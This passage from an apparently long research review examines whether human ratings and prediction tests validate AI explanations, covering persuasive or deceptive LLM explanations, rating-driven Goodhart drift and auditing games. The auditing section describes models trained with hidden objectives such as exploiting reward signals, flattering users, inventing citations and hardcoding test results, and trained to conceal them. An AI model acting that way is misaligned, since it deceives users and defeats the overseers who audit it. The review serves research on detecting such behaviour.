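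J. D. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), argues that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign of truth, because biases such as overconfidence and hindsight can produce it. A scientist who feels that everything has fallen into place may have a good theory or may only be overconfident. Petri Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses the experiments by Keil and colleagues to argue that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and takes seriously the possibility that this is true of scientists too.

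Stephen Grimm gives the feeling of understanding more credit than Trout does. Rozenblit and Keil's results partly support him, because people judged their knowledge of stories and procedures much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. People also lowered their ratings after trying to explain. A feeling that survives such an attempt therefore deserves more trust than an untested one. But this defence doesn't help someone who rates an explanation right after reading it.

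Henk de Regt's reply to Trout, *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004), defends intelligibility rather than the feeling of understanding. Intelligibility depends on whether scientists can use a theory, for instance by seeing roughly what it predicts without doing the full calculation. On this view, intelligibility matters even if the feeling misleads, because science needs theories that people can use.

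De Regt and Trout disagree less about ratings than they seem to. If understanding is an ability, people can demonstrate it by taking a test but not by rating explanations. De Regt's view also doesn't make intelligibility evidence of truth. The applicant who wrongly believes the bank refused them for "low income" has an explanation that is easy to use, but will confidently predict the wrong decision for a rich neighbour.

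### Evidence that could change minds

None of the four experiments directly compares true explanations with false ones. Lombrozo's students chose between more and less probable explanations, and Weisberg's bad explanations were circular but not false. The photocopier study measured cooperation, and Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their own understanding.

A more direct experiment would use events whose causes the researchers know, such as faults they have planted in a machine. They would write a true and a false explanation of each event, matched for length, number of causes and vocabulary, and give participants the evidence an ordinary reader would have. A second group would see the false explanations with fewer causes or some irrelevant science added. If people usually picked the true explanation in both groups, the case against human ratings would be weaker. If they usually picked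 it only in the first group, ratings would be useful only for comparing explanations with similar presentation. If they did no better than chance even in the first group, their approval would not be evidence of truth in such cases.

Medical records could help settle whether the preference for simplicity is a bias. Researchers could find patients with two symptoms that either one disease or a pair of diseases might explain, and count how often each was the cause. If single diseases were the cause about four times as often as the diseases' separate frequencies predict, Lombrozo's students were applying a habit that works for real diseases. If pairs were the cause more often than predicted, perhaps because one illness often leads to another, the habit would mislead doctors as well as students.

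An experiment that measures both the feeling of understanding and the ability to predict in the same people would help settle the dispute about feelings. After reading an explanation, participants would say how well they understood it and then predict new cases. Trout's position would be harder to defend if those who felt they understood also predicted much better, including when the explanation was false and they should have felt uneasy. If the feeling was just as strong in people who predicted badly, Grimm would have to limit its role to cases where people have already tested themselves. De Regt could accept either result, but would face a problem if people who used an explanation skilfully were slower than others to notice that it was false.

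## Whether highly rated explanations help people decide

Even if people can't tell which explanations are true, their ratings might still show which ones are useful. Someone deciding whether to accept a machine's advice may be able to tell whether an explanation helps them decide. Researchers have tested this by recording both what people think of an explanation and how well they decide with it.

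### Recommending films and books

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) is an early study of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The researchers showed people film recommendations with different explanations and asked how likely they were to see each film. The most persuasive explanation was a simple bar chart of the ratings that similar users had given the film.

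Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested in *Explaining Recommendations* whether such explanations also help people choose well. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation, and again after looking at the book's details. The two ratings should match if the explanation is informative, but the explanation based on similar users' ratings led people to overrate the books.

### Why persuasion can look like help

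People who take advice from an AI system can go wrong by accepting a wrong answer, which researchers call overreliance, or by rejecting a right one. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases,

accuracy = *p* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive, so that people accept 10 percentage points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones. Their accuracy then changes by 10 × (2*p* − 1) points, where *p* is the share of answers the system gets right. The same uninformative explanation therefore raises their accuracy by 8 points if the system is right 90% of the time, leaves it unchanged if the system is right half the time, and lowers it by 4 points if the system is right 30% of the time.

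An experimenter who uses a very accurate system can therefore mistake persuasion for help. Measuring how often people accept its right answers separately from how often they accept its wrong ones reduces this risk.

### Trust and performance

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people work with an AI's answers to questions about a text. Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations performed worse. Heatmaps made with integrated gradients got the lowest scores for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but people who saw them performed best.

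This is weaker evidence against ratings than it sounds, because the differences in performance between types of explanation weren't statistically significant. Pafla and colleagues also set the AI to be right only half the time, so participants had to distrust it sometimes to do well. With a more accurate AI, the trusting participants might have done better than the others.

What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They showed everyone an AI's predictions, which were right half the time, and gave half of the participants an explanation for each. ChatGPT had written these bogus explanations around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, and some mentioned the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly knew only the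 artist, the country and the lyrics.

The group with explanations reported more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 in the group without them. But only seven people in the group with explanations ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with ten in the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. The experiment is more useful as a warning about method than as evidence about bogus explanations, because a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have guessed wrongly about behaviour.

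*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared two decision-support systems. People rated one system as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other, and their ratings didn't predict their performance.

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues, 2022) found a similar mismatch, but in its experiment another model used the explanations, not a person. Explanations from one kind of language model scored higher for validity and factual correctness than those from another kind, but they were no more useful to the model that had to classify the examples. Kunz and colleagues suggest that invented details in the lower-scoring explanations may have given the classifying model useful context. The same details could easily mislead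 a person, so this result may not carry over to human readers.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for any answer, right or wrong. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

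Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation directly. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them answers to problems from a hard engineering entrance exam, which most of them couldn't solve. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

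| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

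The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would score zero. Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, but those arguments led them to accept the most wrong answers. They rated the full reasoning helpful least often, although people who saw it were as good as any group at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided arguments were persuasive but not informative. Their figures don't quite support this, because people given any kind of explanation did better than people given none. These differences may be due to chance, though. With about 200 judgements per group, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about five points, and the largest difference between any two groups was 6.6 points.

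People rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the best rating to the one-sided arguments and the worst to the text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced while working towards its answer. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they couldn't show how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer.

A "helpful" rating also seems to have meant different things for different explanations. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, so "helpful" seems to have meant "convincing" here. But when people found the arguments on both sides helpful, they judged 64% of the answers correctly, compared with 51% when they didn't. A developer who saw only the ratings couldn't tell whether "helpful" went with better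 or worse judgements.

### Wrong explanations for right answers

An AI can also give the right answer and explain it wrongly. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who had to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's answers were always right. The incorrect explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but didn't fit the style the AI had named. Afterwards, participants classified more buildings without help:

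| Help from the AI | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While they had the AI's help, people did significantly worse with incorrect explanations than with correct ones. The AI's advice was always correct, so the incorrect explanations must have hurt performance by leading people to override it.

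Spitzer and colleagues also say that incorrect explanations harm people's ability to do the task later, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the later test, people who had seen incorrect explanations did not score significantly differently from those who had seen correct ones, and they still scored higher than people who had never had help. But incorrect explanations did hurt people's learning of the reasons behind the answers. When participants described the styles in their own words, those who had seen incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those who had seen only the answers.

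Self-reported trust hardly reflected these differences. It averaged 48.8% with correct explanations, 47.1% with incorrect ones and 44.7% with answers only. The group that had no AI help reported 46.3%, so differences of this size probably mean little. Asking users how much they trusted the AI would have given a company almost no basis for choosing between the two sets of explanations.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

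The danger is greater when both the answer and the explanation are wrong. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant defending a headline that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis. The assistant names two manufacturing processes, which a reader can look up and confirm are real, and wrongly suggests that they cause large emissions.

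In their experiment, 589 people rated the truth of statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation written by the older model GPT-3, and could change their ratings. Incorrect verdicts made people believe false headlines more, and adding an explanation raised belief by a further 0.32 points. Incorrect verdicts also made people doubt true headlines, and an explanation lowered belief by a further 0.72 points.

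The paper's best-known finding is that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and part of the effect may come from the scale. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point if an honest explanation convinces them, but down three if a deceptive one does. The finding that explanations add to the effect of a false verdict is more secure, because both groups received the same verdict.

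Participants did, however, find deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons given didn't logically support the conclusion. Noticing bad logic doesn't protect people from an explanation whose conclusion follows logically from false premises.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments sway people on matters of common sense. They collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the expected answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer (a bedroom is private and quiet) and one against it (people often share bedrooms).

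Arguments for wrong answers raised the ratings of those answers by almost half a point, while arguments for right answers lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 points on social questions and 0.44 on general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. Without arguments, right answers scored about 1.8 points above wrong ones on social questions and 1.9 on general ones. When each answer came with an argument for it, both gaps shrank to about one point.

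Showing arguments on both sides didn't restore the gaps, which were about 1.0 and 1.5 points. The two-sided explanations that did well in the exam experiment may therefore help people who have no idea of the answer but confuse people who already know it. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, and nobody had to act on any of these ratings.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people how much they trusted an AI's answers, most of which were wrong, and what they based their trust on. About 65% of the time, people said they based it on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59 out of 7. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

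The groups probably differed because people who knew little about the subject had only the explanation to rely on, but people sorted themselves into these groups. Fan and colleagues found that people failed to tell right answers from wrong ones. They did not show that the explanations convinced people completely, since an average of about 4.5 is only slightly above the middle of the scale.

### Screening proposals

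These experiments all used quizzes, and people may behave differently when they do a real job. Harvard D3 describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 entries to a 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and others saw the recommendation with an explanation. According to a UMass seminar announcement, GPT-4 wrote the recommendations and explanations, and the screeners made 3,002 assessments.

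The researchers have changed their interpretation of the results. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) presented an early, fairly hopeful one. Screeners who engaged more deeply with certain recommendations to fail an entry, as measured by their mouse movements, overrode those recommendations more often, especially when they came with an explanation. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny.

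*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later, more pessimistic paper on the experiment. Recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions. Adding explanations made screeners follow the AI more but didn't improve their decisions, because they too often followed it in rejecting entries that an independent panel of experts would have kept. The researchers think screeners relied on the persuasive text instead of checking.

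Both accounts could be true. A minority may have read the explanations critically and overridden the AI, while most read them and agreed. The mouse movements also can't show what caused what, since someone who already disagrees with a recommendation may spend longer on it. And a "wrong" rejection here means one that the panel disagreed with, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

### Optimising for approval

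Developers train language models on human feedback by rewarding the responses that people rate highly, so unreliable ratings can do more harm than if researchers used them only to describe explanations. Palod and colleagues suspect that this training made the one-sided arguments so persuasive, though they didn't test the idea. If they are right, this is an example of the drift Herman warned of, in which selecting explanations by approval makes them more persuasive.

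Schuff and colleagues studied how a score can lose its value in this way. They used a public ranking of systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The score measures how closely a system's answers and sentences match those that people had marked as correct. They had 75 people judge the output of ten of these systems, along with some artificial ones, and compared the judgements with the score. Among systems submitted in the same twelve months, the correlation between the score and the judgements was moderately positive at first, but it fell in later periods and in some cases became negative.

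Goodhart's law would explain the decline. A system's score depends partly on how well it meets users' needs and partly on incidental things, such as how closely it copies the habits of the people who marked the sentences. At first, systems that score higher also meet users' needs better. Once most developers have made those improvements, the remaining differences in score come mainly from the incidental things.

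With only ten real systems, each twelve-month period contained few of them, so the decline could be partly noise. The automatic score lost its value when compared with human ratings, so the study doesn't show that human ratings themselves decay. The same reasoning applies to them, though, because people can reward length and fluency as well as help. A direct test would train successive versions of a model on people's ratings of its explanations and check after each round how many wrong answers people accept. If the ratings and the accepted errors rose together, developers would know that they were training for persuasion.

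### When explanations reduce overreliance

Some experiments have had better results. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and often accept the answer because checking it is too much work. According to Spitzer and colleagues, this implies that an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. For example, if an AI draws a route through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less effort than solving the maze. A paragraph about why the AI is good at mazes would not make the route any easier to check.

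This account fits several other results. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and inconsistencies in the explanations each reduced reliance on wrong answers. Readers can check a source, and they can spot an inconsistency without outside research. Heatmaps usually offer neither. Pafla and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that feature importance scores may hint at what mattered but typically don't let people verify the recommendation.

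The condition that best separates the two groups of results is therefore whether the explanation helps readers check the answer against something else, with no more effort than they are willing to make. In the building experiment, people could compare a correct explanation with the photograph, while the exam candidates mostly had only the model's output to rely on. This is an inference from experiments that also differ in many other ways, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' work supports it most directly.

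Being able to check an explanation helps only if people do it. Palta and colleagues' participants knew what a bedroom is, but the arguments still swayed them. Some researchers have therefore designed systems that make people think first. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices that restricted access to the AI's recommendations so that people had to form their own view, which significantly reduced overreliance. In another, the AI turned its information into questions, which helped people spot flawed reasoning better than explanations from a system that was always right did.

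Explanations can raise people's accuracy even if nobody checks them. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered twelve questions with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If the model was right about most of the questions, just agreeing with it would have produced a similar gain. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to include enough wrong answers and count how many of them people accepted.

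Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and propose that language models supply arguments instead of final decisions in high-stakes work. A doctor, for example, would see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and then choose. The exam experiment gives this idea some support, but the common-sense experiment suggests that arguments on both sides could also make a good doctor doubt a correct diagnosis. Testing the proposal would require doctors, real cases and a comparison group that saw no arguments.

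People tend not to like explanations that require effort. Participants in the food experiment found the restricted system more demanding, and Schuff and colleagues report that its designers found a trade-off between how highly people rated a system and how well they performed with it. People may stop using an explanation they dislike, however much it would have helped them. Ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether that will happen.

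## Whether experiments with people can establish fidelity

Many researchers set people a task instead of asking for ratings, because ratings are a poor guide to performance. Good performance on the task does not establish that an explanation is faithful, since people can predict a model's decisions well from a false explanation. Poor performance does not show that an explanation is false either, because people can fail to make good predictions from a true one. Some researchers still take good performance as evidence of fidelity, reasoning that someone could hardly predict the model's decisions from an explanation unless it were true.

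### Right predictions from a wrong explanation

Suppose 100 people apply to the bank whose program refuses everyone from a certain postcode. Fifty of them live there, and 45 of those 50 have low incomes (bands 0 and 1). Only five of the other 50 applicants do. A reader who wrongly believes that the bank refuses people for low income would make these predictions:

| Applicants | Number | Bank's decision | Reader's prediction |
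|---|---|---|---|
| In the postcode, low income | 45 | Refuse | Refuse |
| In the postcode, higher income | 5 | Refuse | Approve |
| Elsewhere, low income | 5 | Approve | Refuse |
| Elsewhere, higher income | 45 | Approve | Approve |

The reader gets 90 decisions right because income and postcode are correlated. A reader who guessed would get about 50 right, so on the scale that Mayne and colleagues use, the false explanation scores (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The same explanation scored 0 when the test included each of the sixteen possible applicants once.

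Counterfactual simulation can expose the mistake. Suppose the tester switches every applicant's income from low to higher, or the reverse, and asks readers to predict the bank's decisions. Changing income alone never changes a decision, so all 100 decisions stay the same. A reader who relies on income now gets only 10 right, while one who knows about the postcode still gets all 100.

This works only if the tester changes a feature that the explanation gets wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared several ways of altering yes/no questions, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding background facts. Self-explanations helped both people and LLM judges predict the model's answers to the altered questions, but how much they helped depended strongly on the kind of alteration. When the alteration added facts, the stronger LLM judge already predicted 63% of the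 answers without an explanation, which left less room for an explanation to improve its predictions.

Even perfect prediction of a model's output can't show how the model computes it. The bank's formula is 3P + L − 0.2I, where L stands for a late payment. A simpler program that checked only the postcode would make the same decision about all sixteen possible applicants, so no test that records only decisions could distinguish the two. Yet the claim "late payments count for nothing" is true of the simpler program and false of the formula, in which a late payment adds 1 to the score. Prediction can still support claims about how a model's output responds to changes in its input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, explicitly limit the word "explanation" to claims about behaviour.

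### Wrong predictions from a true explanation

Readers can also fail with a completely faithful explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by controlling exactly how faithful each explanation was.

Baer and colleagues drew jagged lines from random numbers and added either a peak or a valley to each, at a random position. They assigned lines with an added peak to class A and lines with an added valley to class B, so they knew the reason for each classification. The random movements produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't easily spot the added one. No AI was involved, although a heatmap supposedly showed which part of the line an AI had used to classify it.

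The researchers divided 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, into four groups. One group saw heatmaps that completely covered the added peak or valley. The other three saw heatmaps shifted sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley. Participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 lines, learning the answer after each, and then for 20 more without feedback. They also described the rule they thought the AI used.

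| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Forward simulation accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy did not differ detectably between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of ten points or more. Someone inferring fidelity from accuracy could not have told the two worst sets of heatmaps apart.

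Inferring the heatmaps' fidelity from one person's score would have been even riskier. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many of the others stayed near chance. The heatmaps were equally faithful for all of them, so the difference must have come from the participants. Six of them described only the coloured areas when asked about the AI's rule, which suggests that they never understood the format.

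High scores were more informative than low ones. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 lines right, so a participant who scored higher had almost certainly seen better heatmaps. This inference works because Baer and colleagues had removed the other ways to get the right answer. Participants had no knowledge of the subject to rely on, and the position of the heatmap was unrelated to the class. In the loan example, by contrast, income gives people another way to get the right answer.

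Predicting well didn't guarantee that people understood the rule, though. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but failed to put it into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap while holding a false belief about the AI.

Participants' ratings would not have revealed who was struggling. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, which had barely beaten guessing, 40% and 37% agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but most correlations were near zero when they were not. Even with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings revealed little about the accuracy of people who scored below 80%.

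Baer and colleagues' experiment shows how fidelity affects readers of one kind of explanation, the heatmap. It could not establish how faithful any explanation was, because the researchers had set that in advance. It also had no comparison group without heatmaps, so the results don't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just didn't help them.

### Predicting real models

With a real model, experimenters usually don't know how faithful an explanation is and can measure only people's performance. They can at least make sure that the performance comes from the explanation, as Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to do in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In their forward simulation test, they asked about different examples from the ones they had explained, because some explanations give away the output. They compared people's accuracy before and after seeing explanations. They also chose examples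 on which the model was right and wrong equally often, so that participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer. They required participants to answer every question, because otherwise a method whose explanations cover only a few cases might have looked better than it was.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that estimated from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME raised participants' accuracy on the income task by 11 points, and a method that showed a similar known example raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. But Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, and about one of those would look significant by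 chance even if none of the methods worked.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated but didn't clearly improve accuracy.

The failures are hard to interpret. On film reviews, LIME changed accuracy by about one point. Its word scores may have been unfaithful to the model, or they may have been faithful but the students couldn't apply what they had learned from sixteen reviews to new ones. Some students did say they had trouble remembering the lessons of the learning phase.

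Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised earlier experiments for always showing people examples without explanations first, because practice could then account for part of the improvement. They therefore gave different explanations to different people. One group saw heatmaps computed from the image without using the model, to control for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. The experiments involved 1,150 people and three tasks.

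In the first task, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three short training sessions with GradCAM heatmaps, participants predicted 84% of its decisions, compared with 63% for people who had seen the images without heatmaps. Three other methods helped people predict the decisions of a model that classified leaves, but the gains were smaller. None of the six methods helped with a model that confused two species of fox.

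Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which regions of an image affected a model's output, but not which features of those regions mattered. For example, a heatmap may correctly highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the model used their shape, size or colour. Across the three tasks, heatmaps helped people less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. If this explanation is right, even a perfectly faithful heatmap could have failed to help people in the task with foxes.

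They also scored the heatmaps with a deletion test and found that better scores didn't go with greater usefulness. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Fidelity can still matter to readers, since Baer and colleagues found that large differences in fidelity matter when the experimenter controls them. The deletion test may have measured fidelity badly, because its results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. The heatmaps also differed in complexity, which could have hidden an effect of fidelity.

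### When readers expect the model to agree with them

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this valid argument more often than the same argument about cats. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) argues that a similar bias distorts prediction tests. People tend to expect a model to answer as they would, so they will predict a good model's answers fairly well even if they ignore the explanation.

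To test this, they used models that answer a question by picking words from a Wikipedia passage. One was fairly accurate. They trained another to find the last word of the question and choose the first place where it appeared in the passage, which was usually a wrong answer. Participants predicted the models' answers with or without highlights on the ten words that an attribution method scored highest, and saw the real answer after each prediction:

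| Model | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Last-word rule | 16% | 58% | 69% |

Without highlights, people facing the last-word model still chose the correct answer in 48% of cases, although they could see that the model seldom did. Highlights helped with both models, but the better method depended on the model. The plain gradient led by 11 points on the last-word model, a statistically significant difference. A researcher who tested only the accurate model would have picked integrated gradients, but its 5-point lead there may be noise.

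In a second experiment, participants saw highlights from two models and had to choose the better one. Choosing between the accurate model and the last-word model, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with the plain gradient. When González and colleagues replaced the last-word model with a mediocre one, accuracy fell to 52% with integrated gradients and 85% with the plain gradient. In half the comments on integrated gradients in this condition, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues accept that integrated gradients may still be the more faithful method, and that an engineer might have made sense of those words. Their experiments can show which method helped these participants, but not which one described the models more accurately.

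They also disagree with Hase and Bansal about whether people should see explanations during the test. González and colleagues left the highlights visible, arguing that people can't learn a model's habits from a few examples and will fall back on their beliefs. But the highlighted words may include the answer, so a participant could copy it without noticing the last-word rule. Colin and colleagues imagine the extreme case of an explanation that only encodes the model's output. Participants who could see it during the test would score perfectly without learning how the model works. Hiding the explanations prevents this, but makes the test depend more on memory.

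### Planting a cause

Researchers can also build a cause into a real model and see whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using models that estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty, so that a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones.

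They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to other images and counting how often the model switched its answer to "before puberty". They called a model faulty only if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. Without such a check, a planted cause can't serve as ground truth, because the model may have ignored it.

Next, they compared each method's heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, guided backpropagation scored 0.81 on the faulty model, and the other three methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67. Guided backpropagation would have ranked first if they had tested only faulty models, but it also scored 0.61 on a sound model that ignored the tag. In 2018, researchers had found that its heatmaps hardly changed when they randomised the model's weights.

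Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue. Besides a heatmap method called SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output, and a method that shows the most influential training images. The table gives the median recommendations:

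| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad and TCAV made people less keen on the faulty model, but no method led them to reject it without a warning, and only TCAV did with one. TCAV is still little help to an engineer who doesn't know what to look for, because it can test only for concepts that someone has thought of.

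These recommendations depend on both the explanation and the reader, so on their own they can't show which one failed. The comparison with the ideal heatmap helps: for dog breeds and the tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 on faulty models and 0.73 on sound ones. If the heatmaps look almost the same whether or not the model uses the tag, even a careful reader can't tell the models apart, so the heatmaps are at least partly at fault.

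### Searching for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to behave in some unwanted way, and investigators who don't know what the behavior is try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward signal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. A success like this is evidence about a team and all its tools together, and doesn't establish that any particular tool gave a faithful explanation, because the team may have found the answer another way. A team also can't play the same game again once it knows the answer.

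Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained the models not to disclose this behaviour. The investigator could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many openings for the tested model to continue.

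Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less, sometimes because the investigator failed to follow up on what they found. One hidden behaviour was faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. A tool correctly identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An experimenter who saw only the investigator's wrong guess might have concluded that the tool had found nothing.

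A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow topic. The differences revealed the topic even when the models processed seemingly unrelated text. A tool can therefore find a planted behaviour by detecting traces of the training, and a behaviour that arose naturally might not leave such traces.

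Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily tools can detect it. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, but ease of detection still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real quirk would arise.

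Karvonen and colleagues had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in a model's ordinary responses, rather than planting it, and then edit the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. When the investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

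Another AI then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools that read internal activity than with the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that was edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. In cases where the edit had changed the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly described the feature as a cause of the behaviour only 0.6% of the time. This suggests that the explanations lacked information the AI needed, though some effects may be impossible to predict from any explanation.

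### Separating the explanation from the reader

What an experiment can validate depends on what the researchers know before they start:

| Design | Known in advance | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
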